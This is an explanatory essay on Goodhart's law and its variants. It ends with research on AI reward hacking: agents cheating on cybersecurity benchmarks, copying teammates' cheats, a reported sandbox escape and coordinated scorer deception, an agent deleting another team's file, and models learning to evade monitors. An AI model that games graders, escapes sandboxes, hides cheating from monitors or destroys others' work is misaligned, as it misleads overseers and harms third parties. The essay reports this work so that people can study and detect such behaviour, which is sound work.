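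An imperfect metric also doesn't always help at first and harm later. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among a model's answers, where the goal can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's computations suggest that with log-normal error, which is heavy-tailed, the goal rises, falls and then rises again, though they warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. A designer who sees the goal start to fall therefore can't be sure what further selection would do.

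### What the metric leaves out

Besides noise and a wrong model, the discrepancy can come from leaving things out of the metric. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the metric. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so past some point more of one means less of another.

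They prove that if the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the metric ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the metric includes, and get a higher score, so the optimisation would not yet have settled. This requires no malice or error, and the optimiser need not even represent the omitted attribute.

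Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The metric includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, giving a goal value of 16. As the optimiser shifts resources equally towards the two measured attributes, revenue and engagement quality, the goal rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes stand at 5. The metric has by then risen from 2 to 10, and it can still reach about 14.1. If attributes cannot fall below zero, the optimiser will continue until diversity and well-being are both zero. The goal is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start.

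The size of the final loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can exceed any given amount if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can compensate indefinitely. The second condition holds, for instance, when each attribute brings less and less benefit relative to its cost as it grows. If the omitted attributes have a minimum that people could live with, the theorem still implies that optimisation drives them there, but the result may be acceptable.

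A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* finds the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that improving any attribute always makes another worse. In reality, there are efficiency gains and deals that benefit everyone. For example, someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can move to the bed without making anything they care about worse.

The objection is partly right. The model allows for spare resources at the start, so the metric can rise for a while without making anyone worse off, and the theorem describes what happens once those resources are used up. But the model rules out attributes that support each other. If users leave a site whose content is all alike, keeping some diversity helps advertising revenue, and the theorem's conclusion no longer follows. The result is therefore strongest for things that compete with the metric for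 the same money, time or attention.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, so that any gain in a suitable metric is also a gain in the goal. In the example, this would prevent both loss and improvement, leaving the goal at 16, because the resources are already in full use. Designers would also find it hard to hold an attribute constant if nobody had listed it. The other remedy is to change the metric regularly, so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Here the designer would reward revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reached 5, and then stop. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough for people to react.

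*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related argument about how much information a metric contains. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a metric will do worse than an uninformed policy, unless the designer has put an astronomical number of bits into specifying that metric. But for any amount of information, some metric exists that produces good outcomes when an agent with limited capabilities maximises it. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", shows only that such a metric exists. It does not identify the metric or how limited the agent must be.

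### A difference in kind or in degree

*Goodhart Taxonomy* separates extremal from regressional Goodhart by whether the problem occurs in an ordinary correlated normal distribution, where only the regressional one does. This test works for the disc, since removing the disc restores the straight-line relation, but it works less well for heavy tails. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* classifies the heavy-tailed collapse as regressional Goodhart, which is reasonable because the designer is still just selecting for independent error and nothing about the error changes at high scores.

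But the same case also fits the definition of extremal Goodhart. Someone who looks only at ordinary scores will learn that a higher score means a better option, which is false at extreme scores. The expected goal value rises and then falls as the score increases, while the distribution of the error stays the same, so whether the relation has changed depends on which of these one means.

The second relation is the one that matters to a designer. It suggests a more useful test, which is whether the expected goal value keeps rising with the score across the full range of scores. If it does, the top scorer is still the best choice and only the forecast needs correcting. If the expected goal value starts to fall at some point, the designer should prefer a lower score, and shrinking every score by the same factor won't help. The two cases differ in kind in this sense, even though a gradual change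 in the tail of the error can lead from one to the other.

A designer who knew the full distribution of goal values and scores, including where the relation between them changes, could calculate the expected goal value at each score and choose the option with the highest. Extremal Goodhart would then be no harder to handle than a noisy test. In practice, extreme scores are rare, so designers have little evidence about them. A coach who has measured only ordinary players can estimate quite well how much a few more inches of height are worth on average, but those measurements give no sign that an extremely tall player might need leg braces.

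## Causal and adversarial Goodhart: acting on the metric

The two remaining variants depend on what someone does about the metric: the designer in causal Goodhart, and another agent in adversarial Goodhart.

Causal Goodhart can happen even when the designer's data are perfect. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Windmills slow the wind, so once an area has enough of them, the model no longer fits.

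### Three places to intervene

The effect of an intervention depends on why the metric and the goal were correlated and on which link the regulator changes.

Sometimes the metric and the goal share a cause, and the regulator changes that cause. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, the same students tend to do well on two tests, partly because some students are good at taking tests. Suppose each score is the sum of knowledge, test-taking skill and luck on the day, all independent and equally variable. The correlation between the two tests is then 2/3. If a teacher coaches everyone until they are equally good at taking tests, both sets of scores rise, but the correlation falls to 1/2, because only knowledge still links them. This does no harm unless the school later uses the first test to choose students for the second.

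In other cases, the goal affects the metric through an intermediary, and the regulator changes the intermediary. A hospital that wants to cure infections might watch its patients' temperature charts, since infections cause fever and fever raises the readings. If it gives every patient paracetamol, the charts improve but the infections remain. The staff also lose a way to tell which patients are infected.

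The regulator can also change the metric directly, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything. If the teacher changes only some of the grades, the grades as a whole remain partly informative.

| What the regulator changes | Metric | Goal | Correlation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared cause | Rises | Rises | Weaker |
| An intermediary | Rises | Unchanged | None |
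| The metric itself | Rises | Unchanged | None |

In the last two rows, all of the rise in M is a rise in ξ.

A failure is causal if it happens when the regulator intervenes on the metric but would not happen if the regulator only used the metric for selection. For example, a hospital that discharges patients with normal temperatures will mostly discharge healthy people, so temperature works for selection. It fails only when the hospital forces the readings down.

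Regulators who misunderstand the causal structure can also go wrong when selecting, but Manheim and Garrabrant class those failures as regressional or extremal. For example, an overlooked intermediary adds another source of noise, so the winner's score overstates its value by more than expected. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find that a system that learns without knowing the causal structure can end up with a metric that diverges from the goal. They describe three causal structures where this happens, one of which is a shared cause.

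### An agent who prepares for the selection

Other agents can spoil a metric even if the regulator only selects. In the case that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell, an agent knows which metric the regulator will use and does some selecting of its own first. They write the regulator's metric and the agent's metric as

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

where G_R and G_A are the two goals and X is the error in the regulator's metric.

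For example, suppose a firm wants able workers and hires whoever interviews best. It finds candidates through an agency, which wants to place those who earn it the most commission. The agency knows how much better each candidate interviews than works (X), and puts forward candidates for whom G_A · X is high. Some bring a high commission and interview better than they work. The others bring a low commission and interview worse than they work, so the firm will probably pass them over.

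Suppose ability, commission and interview error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agency puts forward everyone for whom the product of commission and interview error is positive. The average commission among these candidates is still 0, so a firm that checked this average would notice nothing. But if the firm then hires the top tenth by interview score, the commissions of those hired will average 0.72. Without the agency's filter, they would average 0.

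Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the agent's metric may be useless to the agent until the regulator selects. They say that the agent's goal G_A and metric M_A are uncorrelated beforehand for any normally distributed X, but this is true only if X has a mean of zero. In this example, the firm loses nothing because commission is unrelated to ability, so its new workers are as able as they would have been without the agency's filter. If high-commission candidates tended to be worse workers, the filter would harm the firm.

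Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, discuss the extreme case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. The inquiry into the murders recommended a method for statistically monitoring deaths in general practices. When applied to historical data, that method would have identified Shipman in 1988. Bevan and Hood think it would probably have failed if he had known about it, because he would have kept his patients' deaths below the threshold. He seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. He already had a reason to keep the death rate low, even though nobody had offered him a reward for it.

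### An incentive that gives the agent a motive

In what Manheim and Garrabrant call cobra effects, the regulator gives the agent a reason to act on the metric. The agent starts with a goal G_A, and the regulator adds a reward for the metric, so the agent now pursues G_A + M_R.

The name comes from a story about colonial India, where British authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill them for the money, and India ended up with more cobras than before. The story is poorly documented, and Manheim and Garrabrant call it "supposed", so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

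The cobra story illustrates the mechanism well. The number of dead cobras people hand in depends on both hunting and breeding. Nobody had a reason to breed cobras until the reward was offered, so earlier data would have shown only the effect of hunting. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general case as an agent finding and changing a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. Students who ask pointless questions for marks do the same thing.

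The agent can also respond to an incentive by selecting among its results, as companies do when they publish the best of many private Chatbot Arena scores. This selection makes regressional Goodhart worse.

The line between Campbell's law and the cobra effect is not always clear. Manheim and Garrabrant connect Campbell's law with agents who act without an incentive from the regulator, but Campbell's own example, the Texarkana programme, paid its contractors for higher test scores, which makes it closer to a cobra effect.

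Agents sometimes hold a score down. Soviet planners tended to base each year's target on the previous year's output, so a manager who far exceeded one target would face a harder one the next year. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". The metric can be accurate in this case, but the factory produces less than it could.

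### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives a mathematical model of how people respond to a published rule. It begins with the finding that students' success at school is highly correlated with the number of books in their parents' home. A school could choose students by that number, but parents could then buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

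The model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that gives each applicant +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection. The Contestant sees the rule and may change an applicant's features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). If Δ(x) stands for the features that the applicant ends up presenting, the Contestant's payoff is

f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

averaged over all applicants. The Jury wants to make the correct decision about each applicant's original features, so its payoff is the probability that f(Δ(x)) equals the correct decision h(x).

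An applicant gains 2 by going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1). So applicants move only if they would otherwise be rejected and can reach acceptance at a cost below 2.

Suppose a book costs 0.02 on this scale, so that a family will buy up to just under 100 books to get its child accepted. Families own anywhere from 0 to 400 books, evenly spread, and the school wants to accept children whose families started with more than 200. If it publishes a cutoff of 200, every family with more than 100 books will get in, and the school will wrongly accept children from a quarter of all families. If it publishes a cutoff of 300, only families that started with more than 200 will reach it, and every decision will be correct.

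Hardt and colleagues prove that a raised cutoff of this kind is the best possible rule whenever the cost is separable, meaning that it can be written as max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)), where c₂(y) is the value of where the applicant ends up and c₁(x) is the value of where the applicant started. They also give an efficient algorithm for learning a nearly optimal cutoff from examples.

But the Jury's payoff leaves out what applicants spend. With a cutoff of 300, families that started with 200 to 300 books have to buy unread books to get a place the school already wanted to give them. Families buy the same number of books in total under either cutoff, so raising the cutoff moves the expense from families the school wants to reject to families it wants to accept.

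The solution also depends on knowing everyone's costs. If half the families can get books at half price and the school cannot tell which, even the best cutoffs, between 300 and 400, misclassify one family in eight.

Hardt and colleagues show that, with more general costs, even finding a good approximation to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve.

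Rough estimates of what people lose by gaming a classifier may still be useful. Hardt and colleagues used such estimates to test their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a link to malware, for example, defeats the purpose of the message. The method beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and significant errors in the estimates.

### Improvement and gaming

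In the model, every change applicants make to their features counts as gaming, because the correct decision depends on their original features. In reality, people can also respond to a test by learning the material.

Suppose students' knowledge is evenly spread from 0 to 100, a test measures it exactly, and the pass mark is 60. Every student is willing to work up to 20 hours to pass. They can gain a point by studying for 4 hours, which raises G, or by practising test tricks for 1 hour, which raises only ξ. Students who need extra points will choose the tricks because they take less time, and everyone who starts above 40 will pass. The pass rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent without any student learning more.

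If the examiners raised the pass mark to 80, the right students would pass, as in the school example, but students would still practise tricks.

Now suppose the examiners keep the pass mark at 60 and redesign the test so that tricks take 5 hours per point. Studying becomes the faster way to gain points, but it is worthwhile only for students who start above 55. The pass rate rises to 45 per cent, and the students who moved above the pass mark have gained an average of 2.5 points of real knowledge.

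The better test shows the smaller improvement. An education minister who compared the two by pass rates would choose the wrong one.

### Paying for one task among several

An incentive can also do harm when the metric is accurate and all the work it rewards is useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study workers with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. Tying pay strongly to performance on the measured tasks draws effort away from the others.

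For a simple version, suppose a teacher puts effort a into test preparation and effort b into encouraging curiosity. Each unit of effort on either task gives the teacher 3 units of satisfaction, and the strain of the work, in the same units, is ½(a² + b² + ab). The ab term means that more effort on one task makes the other more tiring. Students need both, so let the goal be a × b. The school can measure only a, and pays a bonus for each unit of it. The teacher then chooses the a and b that maximise satisfaction plus pay minus strain.

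| Bonus per unit | Test preparation | Encouraging curiosity | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, before counting what it costs the school. A bonus of 1.5 doubles test preparation but leaves the goal at its starting value, and a bonus of 3 destroys it. If the two tasks did not compete (if the cost had no ab term), the bonus would increase test preparation without reducing the other task.

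Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. The more strongly workers respond, the more effort they take away from whatever the employer cannot measure. Manheim gives an example from universities, where researchers under pressure to publish in leading journals do better by keeping their data private for further papers than by sharing it.

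Adding more metrics does not necessarily help. As Bevan and Hood summarise the theory, neither a few good measures nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent significant distortion.

### Targets in the English health service

From 2001, the government in England published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each National Health Service trust, an organisation that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services. The rating drew on about 50 targets, and a few key ones mattered most. Managers of trusts with bad ratings risked public embarrassment and dismissal. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 12 hospitals received zero stars in the first year, and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs.

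Ambulance services provide the clearest test. All four countries of the United Kingdom adopted a target of reaching 75 per cent of possibly life-threatening (category A) calls within 8 minutes, although Scotland and Northern Ireland set later deadlines for meeting it. Only England tied the target to star ratings, which covered ambulance trusts from 2002. England set no 8-minute target for the less urgent calls in categories B and C. Bevan and Hamblin report how many of England's 31 ambulance trusts (32 in the first year) reached more than 75 per cent of the calls in each group within 8 minutes.

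| Year | Trusts above 75% for category A | Lowest and highest trust | Trusts above 75% for categories B and C | Lowest and highest trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 3 | 42–87% | 1 | 35–82% |
| 2001–02 | 13 | 57–88% | 1 | 40–82% |
| 2002–03 | 17 | 67–86% | 1 | 32–82% |
| 2003–04 | 22 | 56–87% | 1 | 29–83% |
| 2004–05 | 26 | 68–88% | 1 | 27–85% |

Wales had the same target from 1999 but no star ratings, and did not reach it in these years. Its government responded by lowering the target to 65 and then 60 per cent. Scotland was also below 60 per cent, and Northern Ireland reached 51 per cent in 2005–06.

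Some of England's improvement was false. Health inspectors found that around a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times. Normally, the number of responses falls fairly smoothly as response time increases, but some trusts had a spike at 8 minutes and suspiciously few responses just after it. The inspectors used the number of responses between 7 and 8 minutes to predict how many to expect between 8 and 9, and compared the prediction with the records. They estimated that the corrections raised a trust's performance by at most 6 per cent, while reported improvements were as large as 20 per cent.

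So altered times cannot explain most of the improvement, but there were other ways to game the target. Trusts decided which calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Many staff alleged that their trusts exploited this, although the inspectors found hard evidence only once. Some trusts also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in time. That would improve the figure without false records, but worsen the service for rural patients.

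The problem continued after it was exposed. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but a later audit found that its control room staff had changed nearly 600 category A response times between April 2005 and July 2006.

Hospitals had a four-hour target for time spent in accident and emergency departments. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent by the spring of 2004. For 2004–05, Bevan and Hood compare an official figure of 96 per cent of patients staying no more than four hours with 77 per cent in a patient survey. The survey figure had risen from 69 per cent two years earlier, which suggests that stays did become shorter.

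Hospitals found several ways to meet their targets without serving patients better. Some cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the period when performance counted. Others kept patients waiting in ambulances until the emergency department was confident of seeing them within four hours, which stopped those ambulances from answering other calls. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years. This was a severe case of the multitask problem, in which new appointments did become quicker but follow-up care got worse.

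Bevan and Hood concluded in 2006 that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, partly because nobody audited the data systematically. Later research on the four-hour target is more favourable. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimate that it cut the time affected patients spent in the department by 21 minutes and reduced mortality by 14 per cent. An earlier summary, the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, reports that deaths within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 per cent of affected patients, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. That is a fall of only about 3 per cent, so the 14 per cent figure presumably covers a shorter period.

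Doctors also admitted more patients to hospital under the target. That could be a form of gaming, because the rule counted patients as on time if the hospital discharged, admitted or transferred them within four hours, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The extra admissions might themselves have saved lives, but in the 2019 version of their paper Gruber and colleagues attribute the fall in deaths to the shorter waits.

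The English targets therefore produced widespread gaming and, in at least one important case, large benefits. Evidence that people game a metric does not by itself show that removing the metric would serve the goal better.

### Whether "adversarial" is a mechanism

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy*” objects that the adversarial category is too broad, and that it refers to agents while the other categories are mostly statistical. Manheim's reply in the comments largely concedes the point about mechanisms. He says that all failures with several agents are really single-agent failures, which conflicting goals or poor coordination bring about. The cases above support him:

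| Mechanism | Without another agent | With another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The winner of a fair test was lucky | A company publishes the best score of many private versions |
| Extremal | People eat far more sugar than their ancestors could find | A teacher with a large bonus stops encouraging curiosity |
| Causal | A hospital lowers temperature readings with paracetamol | Ambulance staff rewrite response times |

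The list of four variants classifies failures in two different ways. Three of the names describe how the failure happens, while "adversarial" describes who produces it and why.

The category is still useful in practice because an agent who loses one way of raising the score can look for another, whereas ordinary noise does not change when a designer corrects for it. Past data are also less useful for predicting gaming than for estimating noise. A designer can use old exam results to estimate how much scores vary by luck, but results from before the exam mattered contain little information about how much students will practise tricks once it does.

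*Some Comments* suggests subdividing the category according to how the incentive goes wrong. The highest reward may go to the wrong behaviour, or it may go to the right behaviour while small steps towards that behaviour go unrewarded. Suppose a government taxes a person's entire income at 10 per cent if it is $50,000 or less, and at 15 per cent if it is more. Someone who earns one dollar over the limit takes home about $2,500 less than someone exactly at it. High earners still do best, but people near the limit have a reason to earn less.

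### Classifying failures by the designer's mistake

Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, classifies failures by what the designer got wrong. It models the situation as a chain in which an intervention affects a target, which affects a measurement. Designers can be mistaken about what causes what (structure), the shape of the relationship (function), or the distribution of chance events (randomness).

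If the plaques in Alzheimer's disease are only a symptom, drugs that target them might rest on a mistake about structure. Doctors once advised parents to keep small children away from allergens, but this turned out to make allergies more likely. The post calls this a mistake about function. Someone who prepares for accidents as if their severity had thin tails, when the tails are heavy, is mistaken about randomness.

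The typology also classifies the designer's errors by their cause. The designer's model may have been wrong from the beginning, the world may have changed since, or the designer's own action may have changed the world.

Causal Goodhart becomes a mistake about structure, and extremal Goodhart a mistake about function. Regressional Goodhart fits less naturally. The post describes it as a direct link from the intervention to the measurement that bypasses the target, though one might expect to find it under randomness. This description makes sense if the intervention is the choice of an option, since choosing an option also means choosing its error. But selection then counts as a kind of intervention, so the test that separates causal failures from the rest no longer works.

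The post claims that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding the causal relationships involved, but Manheim and Garrabrant think causal Goodhart requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding. They disagree mostly about what counts as a failure. Manheim and Garrabrant require only that the relationship between metric and goal collapses. The post also requires that the designer expected something better and, with hindsight, should have acted differently. If a planner knows that windmills slow the wind and builds the right number, the result is a failure only under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

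The post classifies adversarial Goodhart as a change in the world between learning and acting. Shipman fits that category, because he would have adapted to a monitoring system for reasons of his own. The cobra breeders fit better under the designer's own action, because they had no reason to breed cobras without the reward.

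## What happens when AI systems are trained on imperfect metrics

Researchers who train AI systems, unlike the inspectors of English hospitals, can run experiments in which they choose the goal and measure it directly.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with GPT-3-generation language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count roughly measures its size) and treated its score as the goal, G. They used this "gold" model in place of human judges to pick the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those choices. Each smaller model's score was the metric, M.

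They then optimised a language model against M, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy step by step. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while M continued to rise.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gold score follows

G = d(α − βd) for best of n

G = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

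The starting policy scores zero, and α and β depend on the method and the reward model.

The square root makes the formulas easier to interpret. Raising the average of a normally distributed score by δ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least δ²/2, so under ideal selection the score rises linearly with d. In the normal model with ε = 1, M would rise by 2d and G by d. This rise in G matches the first formula with α = 1 and β = 0, which is the benign case.

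The coefficient β measures how quickly the gains shrink. Under best of n, the average gain per unit of d starts at α and falls by β with each further unit. Under reinforcement learning, it equals α at d = 1 and falls by β each time d grows by a factor of about 2.7. (This second formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, for the best of about 1,400 answers. It is still 1.16 for the best of 60,000, and returns to zero only at about 200 billion. Best of n therefore takes a lot of compute long before it drives the gold score back to zero. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

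Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a fit made after seeing all the results would be.

They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best of n, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. The same d therefore corresponds to different amounts of optimisation pressure under the two methods. When they compared the methods at equal values of M instead, the curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

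### Larger reward models and more data

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, which helped the gold score hold up under optimisation pressure. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, so all the benefit of size came from the smaller β.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance.

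A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, presumably because it started with better answers. But both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between metric and goal. This is encouraging if it means that more capable models don't exploit a metric faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The reinforcement learning formula also suggests what fresh judgements would be worth. Suppose developers split training into k rounds and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each round covers d/k, and the total becomes

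G = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, offsets some of the loss due to β. New rounds do not reduce the losses already included in α. Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

### Which variants the curves show

M rises roughly linearly with d, and Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between its slope and α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

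The second claim is fairly convincing, because independent, normally distributed error could not produce the fall. Independent heavy-tailed error could, so it remains a rival explanation. Independent error cannot bring the average goal value below its starting level, so a gold score well below zero would count against the heavy-tailed explanation. Both formulas imply an unlimited loss at large enough distances, but their predictions at untested distances are not evidence against that explanation.

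The evidence for the first claim is weaker, because causal Goodhart would look much the same in these experiments. Gao and colleagues illustrate both extremal and causal failure with long answers. They call the failure extremal if longer answers are better only up to a point but the reward model learns that longer is always better. They call it causal if informative answers merely tend to be long, so that rewarding length can add words without adding information. But best of n only selects among finished answers, so it cannot cause a causal failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

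The set-up also leaves out part of the real discrepancy. The gold model and the proxies have the same architecture and may make the same mistakes. Treating the gold score as the goal also ignores the errors of human judges.

Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the metric. They warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could do so.

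### Agents that pass without solving the task

Researchers call metric gaming by AI systems "reward hacking". AI agents can now run commands, read files and search the web, so they can act on the metric in more ways than a model that only writes answers for a reward model to score.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the gap between metric and goal directly. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. If G is the rate of honest solutions, the gap ξ is 15.4 percentage points, or 37 per cent of all passes. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the flag from the test's own files.

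These are causal failures, because finding a published flag raises the pass rate without any of the skill the test is meant to measure. Kouremetis added instructions to test whether the agents had cheated because they didn't know that searching was against the rules. With the strictest version, which listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Unclear rules may therefore explain much of the original cheating, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions.

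The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. This might be adversarial Goodhart, with agents looking for a new route after losing the old one. Alternatively, the instruction against searching the web may have worked better than the rest of the prompt, leaving probing as a larger share of what remained.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too.

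Cheating carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when given an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

These agents cheated more without further training or stronger selection. They may have misunderstood the goal, treating an accepted cheat as evidence of what the task allowed. But that makes it harder to explain why most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. How much of this was due to seeing the cheat depends on how many would have cheated anyway.

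Agents can take this much further. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox (a closed test environment) and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Gao and colleagues' models were too weak to attempt this kind of manipulation, although a single incident is little evidence of how often it happens.

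### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often agents running on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks, with each model's rate averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

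Noise cannot explain a spread this large, but it makes the order at the top uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1 per cent, with an interval from 1.2 to 7.8. The lowest of 20 noisy rates is also probably a little too low, for the same reason that the highest of 20 scores is too high.

The rates combine several kinds of failure, since Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The metric accurately measured the freed space but left out the other team's work. This resembles the omitted attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, whereas tampering with the scorer is a causal failure.

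The low rates for some of the newest models suggest that more capable agents do not necessarily cheat more. These models may have learned to do tasks as intended, or they may be better at recognising a test. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that training can also make cheating harder to see, because a model penalised for detected cheating may learn to cheat in ways its monitor misses.

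Measured cheating rates also depend on how researchers look for cheating. Kouremetis contrasts the 37 per cent figure with an audit by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from the benchmark Cybench. Kouremetis's figure is a share of passes, while NIST's is a share of all logs, but Kouremetis's would still be about 15 per cent as a share of all runs. NIST describes its results as detections by one tool and warns against reading them as absolute claims about a model. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly treats the rates found by its automated monitor as lower bounds.

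*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports tests of AI judges on Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' runs on command-line tasks. At a setting where the judges wrongly flagged 5 per cent of honest runs, they caught 62 per cent of cheating runs when they could read the agent's reasoning and 44 per cent when they saw only its actions. With that many false alarms, a judge alone could not establish that a model cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs.

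One way to measure cheating without an AI judge or human inspection is to plant loopholes and have a program detect when agents use them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with terminal and coding tasks. The program can count these cheats reliably, but agents might exploit planted loopholes more or less often than the flaws in real tests.

### Models that follow the grader

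A cheating rate measures how often a model cheats but doesn't explain why. The model might have learned a few tricks that happened to score well, or it might work out what the grader checks and aim at that. A grader is any process that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, a model that aims for a high score behaves just like one that follows the developer's intentions.

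In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model follows its grader by changing what it believes about that grader. They train two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set might describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty, while the other reverses these preferences. They then give both copies the same task and measure the difference in their behaviour.

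They could have stated the invented preferences in the prompt, but many of them are implausible, and a capable model might detect that it is being tested and choose whatever the evaluator seems to want.

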